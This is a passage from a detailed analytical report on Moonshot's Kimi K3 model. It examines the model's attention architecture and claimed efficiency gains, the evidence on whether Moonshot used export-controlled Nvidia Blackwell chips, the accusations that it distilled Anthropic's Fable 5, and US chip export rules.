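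A table of fixed size cannot reproduce an exact phrase from far back in a long text. K3 therefore has a layer that compares all the tokens after every three KDA layers, and one more at the end, for a total of 24 such layers.

The mixture saves the most memory and arithmetic when texts are very long. At a million tokens, the 24 full layers store about 29 gigabytes of information about the text. If all 93 layers were full, they would store 112 gigabytes, which is more than an H100's memory can hold. Comparing the tokens would then take 12 to 15 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model, instead of three to four times. At 8,000 tokens, where pre-training began, using 93 full layers would add only about 10 per cent to the rest of the model's arithmetic, so KDA probably mattered much more for the last stages of pre-training and for reinforcement learning than for the bulk of the run.

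Moonshot first tried KDA in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters that it released in October 2025. According to codepointer, Moonshot tested KDA's separate fading rates on three artificial tasks, such as repeating a sequence backwards. KDA did at least as well as an older design with one rate for the whole table, and on two of the tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third as many training steps. These tests used at most 2,048 tokens, so K3's own results are a better sign that the design works on long texts. On BrowseComp, a web search test, K3 scored 91.2 when the system condensed its notes after 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything, up to a million tokens.

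#### Making the calculation suit the chip

KDA saves arithmetic, but its simplest form would run inefficiently on a GPU. An H100 does about 990 trillion FLOP/s on its matrix units, which multiply whole tables of numbers, but only about 67 trillion on its general-purpose cores. Updating a KDA table one token at a time doesn't use the matrix units, so Moonshot's software processes 16 tokens together.

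To compare tokens within such a block that have faded by different amounts, the software divides by the total fading so far. In Kimi Linear, a row could fade almost to zero in a single step, and dividing by such a small number can give a result too large for BF16. To avoid this, the software calculated part of each block with a slower method that could not use the matrix units.

K3 limits the fading so that a row keeps at least e⁻⁵ of its contents, or about 0.7 per cent, at each step. Over 16 steps, dividing by the fading can therefore enlarge a number by at most e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. BF16 can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the whole block can run on the matrix units.

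Diogenes credits this change with a tenfold improvement in hardware utilisation. The tenfold figure can only refer to one part of the attention calculation. Together, the KDA table updates make up less than half a per cent of K3's arithmetic, although they would take a larger share of the time if they ran on the slow cores.

Very long texts also have to be split among several GPUs. Each GPU can work out how its part of the text would change any table it receives, so the GPUs only need to exchange small summaries. Rots ran this scheme on four processes and got the same result as with one process, apart from rounding errors.

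#### Pausing unfinished attempts

In reinforcement learning, some attempts take far longer than others, which could leave chips waiting for the last few. Moonshot's system stops generating attempts once a set share has finished, trains on those, and continues the others in the next round. It can wake a paused sandbox in 49 milliseconds. The training has to allow for the fact that an older version of the model produced part of each resumed attempt.

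Moonshot also uses the same GPUs to generate responses and to train on them, so it did not need a second cluster for reinforcement learning. It did the same with K2, where loading updated parameters for the next round of responses took less than 30 seconds.

### Attention Residuals

In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which becomes the next layer's input. After dozens of layers, an early layer's contribution is hard to pick out, and late layers have to produce large outputs to make any difference. With Attention Residuals, each layer can weight the totals from different earlier points separately. To limit the data traffic this causes, K3 groups its layers into eight blocks of up to 12. Each layer weights only the totals from the finished blocks and the running total from its own block.

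The eight block totals together come to 57,344 numbers per token, as many as a single layer sends to its experts. Each GPU also keeps the totals it has already received, so other GPUs don't have to send them again. Chen and colleagues report that the block design makes training 1.25 times as compute-efficient. It also adds 4 per cent to training time, which reduces the gain to about 1.2 times.

### The claimed 2.5-fold gain over K2

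The 1.25-fold gain is one part of Moonshot's larger claim that K3 improved scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times. According to Codepointer, Moonshot fitted a curve for each design, K2 and K3, showing how validation loss (the model's error when it predicts text it has not trained on) falls as training compute grows. The K3 curve reaches K2's loss with 2.5 times fewer FLOP.

The figure means that the same loss can be reached with 2.5 times less compute. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* wrongly describes it as a measure of model improvement for a given amount of compute. That improvement is much smaller than 2.5 times, because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows.

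If the gain from Attention Residuals holds at K3's size and multiplies with the other gains, then the rest of the architecture, the data and the training methods together contributed a factor of two. Genaiassembling attributes part of the gain to training.

Moonshot measured the 2.5-fold gain by the number of operations the model needs, so it shouldn't include MoonEP, which Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) counts as a key part of it. MoonEP balances the load so that the chips finish sooner, but the number of operations stays the same. Any time it saved therefore comes on top of the 2.5-fold gain. The saving in GPU-hours could also be smaller than 2.5 times. If K2 ran at 35 per cent utilisation and K3 at 30, it would be about 2.1 times.

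Taken at face value, the claim gives K3's training compute in K2 terms, which is how much compute K2's design and data would have needed to reach the same loss. The last two columns show how long the reported number of chips would take to supply that compute at 35 per cent utilisation.

| Assumed tokens | K3's training compute | K2-equivalent compute | Compared with K2's own | K2's design on 20,000 H100s | K2's design on 20,000 H20s |
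|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 times | 41 days | 271 days |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 to 16 times | 78 days | 524 days |

If the cluster has H100s or equally fast chips, Moonshot could have reached K3's loss in under three months even with K2's design. The more efficient design would have freed chips for customers and experiments, but the training would not have depended on it. With H20s, the more efficient design would have been decisive, because training with K2's design would have taken 9 to 17 months. In the 30-trillion-token case, that is longer than the year between the two models.

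The 2.5 figure has limits as evidence. Companies usually fit such curves to much smaller training runs and extrapolate, but the gap between two designs can widen or narrow with size. The figure also depends on the text Moonshot used to measure the loss, because a new mixture of training data that resembles that text more closely can lower the loss without making the model more capable. Better data might include the outputs of rival models, so the figure does not rule out distillation. It also describes pre-training, while much of K3's skill at long programming tasks probably comes from reinforcement learning.

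Rots's reconstruction confirms Moonshot's published parameter counts. It does not test the efficiency claim, because the largest model Rots trained has about 20 million parameters. A proper test would mean training both designs at several sizes on the same text and comparing the curves. Anyone with a modest cluster could do this for the architecture, which Moonshot has published. Testing the full 2.5-fold gain would also require Moonshot's training data, which the company has not released.

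### The hardware in Moonshot's documents

Moonshot names several chips in its documents but doesn't link any of them to K3's main training run. Besides the H200 in its kernel tests, the launch post mentions the less powerful Nvidia L20 data-centre chip and a processor from an unnamed "alternative vendor". The H20 appears more often. Moonshot measured MoonEP on it and adjusted the GPU tasks in SWE-Marathon to suit it. *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li et al., 2026), the software that runs KDA on the chips, also refers readers to a set of H20 measurements.

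Engineers usually measure their software on the machines they have, so Moonshot's engineers probably had regular access to H20s, but that is weak evidence about the training run. The published version of FlashKDA covers only the forward calculation, so it cannot train a model. It also requires Hopper or newer chips, which include Blackwell. MoonEP's example settings, with 256 experts and 8 chosen per token, are from DeepSeek's V3, not K3.

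K3's number format is equally weak evidence in the other direction, that Moonshot used Blackwell chips. From the fine-tuning stage onward, Moonshot used low-precision parameters in MXFP4, a format that takes about half a byte per number. Blackwell chips can calculate in MXFP4 directly, unlike Hopper chips. But training software can imitate the format's rounding on any chip. Moonshot also says it chose MXFP4 to let K3 run on a wide range of hardware, so the choice may reflect what customers own rather than what Moonshot trained on.

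Moonshot's engineering makes the Hopper explanation believable, and K2 is a precedent for it. But almost nothing in K3's design is useful only on Hopper chips. Reducing traffic and balancing loads matter more on a faster chip, which loses more computation when idle. Genaiassembling reports that Kimi paused new subscriptions for lack of compute, so training and customers were probably competing for the same machines. That shortage doesn't show which chips were scarce, because a company short of compute would want an efficient model whether it relied on Alibaba's Hopper chips alone or also rented Blackwell chips by the hour.

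## The case that Blackwell chips abroad did part of the work

On 22 July 2026, less than a week after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using GB300s, which are among the fastest Blackwell chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*.

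Kratsios states as fact that Moonshot acquired the servers and used GB300s in Thailand, but he infers that it used them for training. He published no evidence and gives no dates or number of chips. Although the same post accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make K3, his statement about the chips refers to the company's models in general, so it could be true even if Moonshot used them only to train another Kimi model.

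Some outlets made the claim sound firmer than it was. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, left out the word "likely". Saleem (2026), in *Moonshot Owns Secret NVIDIA GB300 Servers*, first wrote that Kratsios had "solid evidence", then changed this to "information" to match Kratsios's rewording.

### What unnamed sources added

About a week later, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells (*Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*, 2026). This is the only account that ties Blackwell chips directly to K3. It is unclear how the three people knew this, or whether they learned it independently of the US government.

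Their account does not match Kratsios's on where the chips were. As Ferreira relays it, Moonshot used Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers, some of them in different data centres. Ferreira describes this as a way around Chinese import controls, which would put the chips in China, not Thailand. The accounts may also differ on the chip model, because eight-chip servers normally contain B200s or B300s, while Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72. Both accounts could be true, but they would then describe different machines, so neither would confirm the other's details.

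Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with Moonshot, was vaguer. According to The Next Web, this person said the company had a channel for using Blackwells through Southeast Asia but did not specify whether it rented or bought them, which matters legally. The Next Web's summary of the story names Thailand, but the article does not attribute to this person either that detail or any claim that the chips trained K3.

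### Replies and later developments

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment in July, but the Chinese embassy in Washington did. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Liu's denial covers the whole post, but his reason, that China respects intellectual property, addresses only the charge of distillation, not the one about chips. China also insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

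The Thai government and Thai data centre companies do not appear to have replied publicly to the accusation against Moonshot. The closest statement is a denial from May, before that accusation was made. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) quotes a representative of the Thai company Siam AI, who said the company was not involved in the suspected smuggling and imported GPUs for its own use.

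The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, confirmed that it was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were using advanced American chips. The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (2026) reports that discussions about putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist were preliminary. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Bureau had published no finding, prosecutors had charged no one, and Kratsios had not withdrawn the accusation.

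Documents about Moonshot and Blackwell chips surfaced in November, but they concern the period after K3. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg story based on financing documents, which show that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). The owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor and had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

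Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Super Micro, which made the servers, said it did no business with them. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

These servers cannot have trained K3, which was already public when Moonshot reportedly signed the deal. They would have added little computing power anyway, since at the usual eight chips per server they contain 256 B300s, which together are about as fast as 580 H100s. But the arrangement closely resembles the one The Information described, with eight-chip servers held by Chinese intermediaries. If the documents are genuine, they make that account more believable.

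The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips in Indonesia* reports that Moonshot dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US restricted remote access to such chips in November. The Bureau's announcement of the restriction, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention Moonshot, so it is not a finding on Kratsios's accusation.

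### How GB300s compare with the Hopper cluster

A GB300 does about 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s in dense BF16, about 2.5 times as much as an H100. About 7,900 GB300s, or 110 racks, match the peak speed of 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s. If Alibaba's chips are H20s, about 1,200 GB300s, or 17 racks, would match them. The table is calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

| | 20,000 H100s | 20,000 H200s | 20,000 H20s | 7,900 GB300s |
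|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (FLOP/s, dense BF16) | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total memory | 1,600 TB | 2,820 TB | 1,920 TB | about 2,200 TB |
| Total memory speed | 67,000 TB/s | 96,000 TB/s | 80,000 TB/s | 63,000 TB/s |
| Chips joined by NVLink | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72 |

Two clusters with the same peak speed can do different amounts of work, because utilisation varies. SK Telecom's plan for A.X K2 implied a utilisation of about 23 per cent on B200s. If Moonshot got 23 per cent from GB300s and 35 per cent from Hopper chips, it would need about 12,000 GB300s to replace the cluster of 20,000 Hoppers.

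Even far fewer Blackwell chips could have made a real difference to K3. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that an Indonesian telecommunications company bought 32 racks of GB200s, 2,304 chips in all, for about $100 million, with a customer already lined up. The GB200 is about as fast as the GB300 in BF16. At 35 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size could train K3 on 30 trillion tokens in about three and a half months. Moonshot is not known to have had the use of this many Blackwell chips.

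#### Memory and links

One GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of memory. K3 takes up 39 terabytes during training, which would just fit into two racks, and three racks would leave room for intermediate results. Holding the same 39 terabytes would take about 490 H100s.

The 72 chips in a rack can also exchange data over NVLink at 1.8 terabytes per second each, twice the H100's rate. If Moonshot used 64 of them, each chip could hold 14 of the 896 experts in every layer, and all the traffic between experts would stay on NVLink. Doing the same on eight-GPU Hopper machines requires cutting the model into about 31 stages. GB300s would need only a few stages, so they would spend less time idle.

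A GB300 is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and about six times as fast in Nvidia's four-bit format. These speedups probably mattered less for pre-training, since Moonshot mentions low-precision parameters only for the later stages.

#### Reinforcement learning and serving

Blackwell chips would have been most useful for generating text with K3, both in reinforcement learning and for customers. Once a chip has read an expert's parameters from memory, it can use them for many texts at once, so efficiency rises with the number of texts. K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, so each expert gets an average of one token for every 56 texts in progress.

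Memory limits how many texts a system can work on at once. K3's parameters take about 1.5 terabytes at half a byte each, which leaves 18.5 terabytes of a GB300 rack for data about the texts. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 3 gigabytes of that space, so the rack could handle up to about 6,000 such texts at once, and each expert would get more than 100 tokens per reading. A group of 64 H20s, the smallest that Moonshot recommends for running K3 on that chip, has room for about 1,500 such texts, which would give each expert about 26 tokens per reading. The real numbers would be lower for both systems because the chips also need memory for other things.

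Hopper chips are still competitive at generating text. When memory bandwidth is the limit, 20,000 H200s would generate it about one and a half times as fast as 7,900 GB300s.

K3's reinforcement learning would not have needed thousands of GB300s, though. If the model made 51 million attempts at tasks and used 5 per cent of the chips' peak speed while generating them, eight racks could have generated attempts of 50,000 tokens each in 90 days. Attempts of 200,000 tokens each would have needed 30 racks in the same time.

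Reinforcement learning is also easier to do far from the main cluster than pre-training is. In pre-training, copies of the model normally exchange corrections after every batch of text. For K3, these come to about 5.6 terabytes in BF16, which would take over seven minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Faster lines exist, and engineers can make the exchanges less frequent, but pre-training across distant sites is still difficult. In reinforcement learning, the site that generates the attempts only needs new parameters once per round. At half a byte each, they take about two minutes to send over the same line. Chips in Thailand, or scattered over several data centres in China, would therefore have suited reinforcement learning much better than pre-training. If The Information's sources are right that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwells, it may have used them for reinforcement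 learning.

### Whether Moonshot needed these chips

If Alibaba supplied 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s, Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 without Blackwells. In that case, K3's size and quality don't support the accusation, which depends entirely on evidence that Moonshot used Blackwells. Moonshot may still have used them even if it didn't need them for pre-training. It was so short of computing power that it paused new subscriptions, and even a few racks of Blackwells abroad would have freed Hoppers to serve customers.

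If the cluster consists of H20s, however, pre-training on 30 trillion tokens would have taken 210 days at 35 per cent utilisation, and 17 racks of GB300s could have halved that time. According to Ferreira, Moonshot serves its users on H20s, so the company probably has some, but that does not establish which chips Alibaba supplied.

Moonshot has probably had some access to Blackwell chips, since a US official, The Information's sources and Bloomberg's source all say so. Stan cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, so such access would not be unusual. The details have much less support. Only Kratsios places the chips in Thailand, and only The Information's three sources say Moonshot used them to train K3. Nobody has said publicly how many there were or which stage of training they were used for.

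### Records that could settle the question

Moonshot's training logs would be the best evidence, because they normally record which machines ran each job and for how long. A data centre's contracts and bills could show whether Moonshot rented GB300s before July 2026 and for how many GPU-hours. Nvidia and the companies that build its servers could compare serial numbers from a Thai data centre with their sales and repair records.

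The new US rule may produce some of this information. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. But the rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That was four months after K3's release, so investigators would still have to obtain the older records.

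Stan reports that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. Companies that list there normally disclose how much of their purchasing goes to their five largest suppliers, though often without naming them, and describe serious legal risks. These disclosures could show how much Moonshot spent on computing while it was making K3, and perhaps how much of that went to companies other than Alibaba. Connecting any of those purchases to K3 would still require the logs.

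## The case that Kimi K3 learned from American models

In the post accusing Moonshot of using banned chips, Kratsios also said the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build K3. According to The Next Web, he said Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation and kept changing how it accessed American models to avoid detection. He objected only to covert distillation.

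### The evidence and the replies

*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3. Anthropic had made a more specific accusation about older Claude models five months earlier. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Anthropic said on 23 February that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. Noqta (2026) puts Moonshot's share at about 3.4 million, though it wrongly lists Alibaba in place of DeepSeek.

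Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to tell whether other companies harvested Claude's answers, but it also competes with the companies it accused. Even if its figures are right, they show only that Moonshot had harvested answers before, which makes the later accusation about Kimi K3 more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Moonshot's launch post suggests that the company had access to Fable 5's answers before K3 came out. The post gives Fable 5's scores on two of Moonshot's internal tests, so somebody must have run Fable 5 on those tests. But companies routinely test their rivals' models, and the scores don't show that Moonshot trained on the answers.

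Some people also point out that Kimi models sometimes call themselves Claude. China-US Focus says the likely cause is a configuration error or the user's prompt. A model could also pick up the name from the many conversations with Claude on the web. Kimi models were already calling themselves Claude by May, before Fable 5 was released, so this behavior cannot show that Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

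The best-known reply from Moonshot's side is a joke by an employee, Randy Xian, quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Xian joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. Shen also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright point is an objection to the word "theft" and doesn't bear on whether the distillation took place.

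The Chinese government made the same point about timing. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (27 July 2026), a spokesperson also said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports one clear example, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Kratsios says that Moonshot broke the American companies' terms of service.

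### What distillation saves

In the simplest form of distillation, a company sends many tasks to a stronger model, called the teacher, and collects its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, much as in pre-training. The student can learn from every token, while in reinforcement learning the only feedback is often whether a whole attempt succeeded.

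The difference is largest on tasks the student rarely solves. Suppose K3 solves a programming task once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is 50,000 tokens long. Generating those 1,000 attempts takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP and yields one success to learn from. Training on one solution of the same length from a teacher takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times less. One solution won't teach K3 the skill, but thousands on similar tasks might raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work well.

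DeepSeek compared the two methods in its 2025 paper on R1, its first major reasoning model, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the starting point for both. The model solved 47 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on answers from the much larger R1.

Moonshot would probably have gained less from Claude than DeepSeek did from R1, because DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning, while American companies usually show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, argues that training on another model's answers mostly transfers style and tone, not deeper reasoning. DeepSeek's result suggests that this claim is too strong when the answers include the reasoning, but it may be closer to the truth when they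 don't.

A teacher model can also help without writing solutions. It can create practice tasks, write tests for them, or grade the student model's attempts. This improves the training data, but the student still has to do its own trial and error.

Moonshot's technical report also uses the word "distillation", but for the step in which nine specialised models guide the training of the final K3. genaiassembling notes that Moonshot built all nine in-house, which neither confirms nor refutes Kratsios's accusation. According to Diogenes, the specialists were trained after a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. If some of those answers came from Claude, all nine specialists could have learned from them and passed the benefit on to K3.

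### What it cannot save

Distillation barely changes the compute needed for pre-training. Each training token takes about 625 billion FLOP, whether a person, an earlier Kimi model or Claude wrote it. Better text could reduce the number of tokens needed, but Moonshot could hardly have obtained enough from Fable 5 to make much difference.

Suppose Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges with Fable 5, the number Anthropic reportedly attributed to it in February, and each answer was 5,000 tokens long. The answers would total 17 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of a 30-trillion-token pre-training run. At the price Fortune gives for Fable, $50 per million output tokens, they would have cost about $850,000. A trillion tokens would have cost $50 million and made up only about 3 per cent of the run. Flat-rate subscriptions might have been cheaper, but they would have required many accounts.

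Seventeen billion tokens is a lot for fine-tuning. Training K3 on them once would take about 10²² FLOP, or less than half an hour on 20,000 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation. Distillation could therefore have substantially improved K3's later training while adding almost nothing to its training compute.

K3's later training still took substantial compute, however. Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes for reinforcement learning and testing, which it would hardly have needed if it had mainly copied finished answers.

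### The dates

Xian's 15 days leave out an earlier period when Fable 5 was available. Bartak (2026), in *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5*, writes that Fable vanished for 19 days. That gap is unlikely to fall between 1 July and his post of 22 July, because testers were using the model in those weeks. More likely, 1 July was when it returned. That would mean Anthropic withdrew it around 12 June, after customers had been able to use it. Moonshot could still have used any answers it collected before the withdrawal.

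Moonshot has not said when K3's pre-training ended, but one can estimate it by working backwards from the launch on 16 July. In the middle case, with 30 trillion tokens and all 20,000 chips running as fast as H100s, pre-training takes about 31 days and reinforcement learning takes 9 to 36 days. The table assumes another two weeks in total for fine-tuning, combining the specialists and testing. The table's dates are the latest that fit these assumptions, and the real ones were probably earlier because Moonshot also had customers to serve.

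| Stage | Latest dates, short reinforcement learning | Latest dates, long reinforcement learning | Could it have used Fable 5's outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 23 May to 23 June | 26 April to 27 May | At most near the end |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, combining and testing | 23 June to 16 July | 27 May to 16 July | Yes |

MindStudio says companies fix their training data months before release, which makes it even less likely that Fable 5 contributed to pre-training. Moonshot AI says in its launch post that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's GPU kernel optimisation. The post gives no date for this, but the claim suggests that K3 was already good at programming some time before launch.

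Xian is therefore right that Moonshot could not have built K3 from Fable 5 in 15 days. But distillation doesn't require training a new model from scratch. Moonshot could have collected 3.4 million answers in 15 days at fewer than three a second, and the fine-tuning would have been quick. Checking the answers and repeating some of the reinforcement learning would have taken longer, so a late addition would have been possible but rushed.

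The timing argument is also weaker against the broader accusation that Moonshot distilled American models in general. Older Claude models were available throughout K3's development, so Moonshot could have used their answers at any stage. If American models helped K3 a great deal, the help probably came mainly from these older ones.

### K3's results against its alleged teacher

Arena, a company that ranks models by asking people to choose between their answers, ranked K3 ahead of Fable 5 for building web interfaces. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese companies advance mainly by distillation. He said they "might actually just be really good at developing models".

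Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives the scores as 1,678 for K3 and 1,634 for Fable 5. On the scale Arena uses, a 44-point lead means people would prefer K3's work about 56 per cent of the time. The lead is real but small, and it applies to only one kind of task.

A distilled model can also outperform the model it learned from. It might learn the basics of web design from Claude's answers and then improve through its own reinforcement learning, or it might combine what it learned from several models. K3's first place therefore doesn't rule out distillation, but it does show that Moonshot did more than imitate Fable 5, because a model that only reproduced Fable's answers wouldn't be expected to win more often than Fable.

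Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA* supports this with a broader comparison of the two models, covering more than 1,000 tasks. K3 did better at command-line work and symbolic mathematics, and Fable did better at web tasks and data visualisation. Sending each task to the more suitable model gave better results than using either alone, which would not happen if K3 were a slightly worse copy of Fable with the same weaknesses. Fireworks has an interest in the result because it sells access to K3. Different weaknesses also don't rule out some distillation.

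Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, reached a similar view before Kratsios made his accusation. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), he argues that if distillation contributed to K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree", because Moonshot was clearly solving the same engineering problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. K3's design and its use of reinforcement learning support his point about engineering, but they give little evidence of where the fine-tuning examples came from, and leaderboard results can't settle that question either.

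Anthropic's records could show whether accounts linked to Moonshot collected answers from Fable 5, and Moonshot's fine-tuning data could show whether it used them. K3's weights are public, so outsiders can also run a weaker test by measuring whether K3 assigns unusually high probability to Fable 5's answers compared with those of other models. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because Fable 5 may write much like older Claude models, and K3 could have learned that style from their answers, which are common on the web.

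### What this means for the 20,000 chips

If Moonshot did distil Claude, K3's training compute is still roughly what its size and number of tokens imply, but reaching the same ability without Claude would have taken more. If Moonshot would otherwise have needed twice as much reinforcement learning, that would have added 9 to 36 days on 20,000 H100s, and the whole run would still have fitted into the year between K2 and K3. Distillation could have saved even more compute on experiments, since a company that can study a rival's answers has fewer approaches to try for itself.

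If the accusation is false, Moonshot had to produce that training signal itself or find it elsewhere, and K3 is stronger evidence of what an efficient company can do with limited hardware. Even then, Moonshot had the advantage of following others. Lambert argues that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach, and a company can learn from competitors' published research and products without training on their outputs.

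Distillation does not explain how Moonshot did the pre-training, whichever Hopper chips the Alibaba cluster contains. If they are H100s, H800s or H200s, Moonshot needed no help from Claude to do it. If they are H20s, pre-training would have taken months, and Claude's answers would have shortened that time very little.

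## Which Hopper chips these could be, and what the law allows

Pre-training Kimi K3 would have taken weeks on 20,000 H800s or H200s, but months on the same number of H20s. US export rules help narrow down which chips Alibaba supplied, because Nvidia could sell each type of Hopper chip to Chinese companies only at certain times. The rules also treat a chip in Beijing very differently from a chip in Malaysia that a Beijing company rents over the internet.

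### What Nvidia could sell to China, and when

The rules score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H800 and H200 score the same, and the H20 scores about 2,370.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to export chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Bureau's policy was to refuse licences for China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links. From the spring of 2023, Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

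They had about seven months to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, dropped the link-speed test, so the H800's performance score alone was enough to require a licence. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives 17 November as the effective date, but the government told Nvidia in late October to stop sales immediately. The October rule also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China.

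Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. Its score is just under 2,400, where milder restrictions begin for a chip of its size. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules that tightened US controls further from December 2024 onward. H20 sales continued until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for those too. Officials promised licences in July and began issuing them in August, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying it.

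The H200 became available in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed it would refuse licences, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000. That includes the H200 but not Blackwell's B200, which scores about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP score | When Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies |
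|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Almost never before January 2026; case by case since |
| H800 | 15,800 | Freely from spring to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Freely from early 2024 to April 2025; with a licence from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |

### How many H200s reached China

The H200 licences come with many conditions. Nvidia's total shipments to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American users, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology. Each chip must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on its way from Taiwan, which allows the US to collect a 25 per cent tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s under these terms.

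Neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a count of H200s delivered. A US official reportedly called the volume trivial, but an official might say that even of 20,000 chips, which would be enough to train K3 but only about 2 per cent of the million that the policy could allow.

China has also limited imports. Tang and Tran relay reports that Beijing approved foreign chips selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese ones under a "70:30" ratio. Regulators reportedly warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Alibaba would therefore have needed Chinese approval as well as a US licence to import H200s.

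There was little time to import them for K3. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens using the whole cluster, pre-training had to start by late April or late May. The licensing policy dates from mid-January, so Nvidia would have had three to four months to obtain the licences and send 20,000 chips through an American laboratory. In the same period, Alibaba would have had to get Beijing's approval and install the chips.

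### Renting a chip instead of buying it

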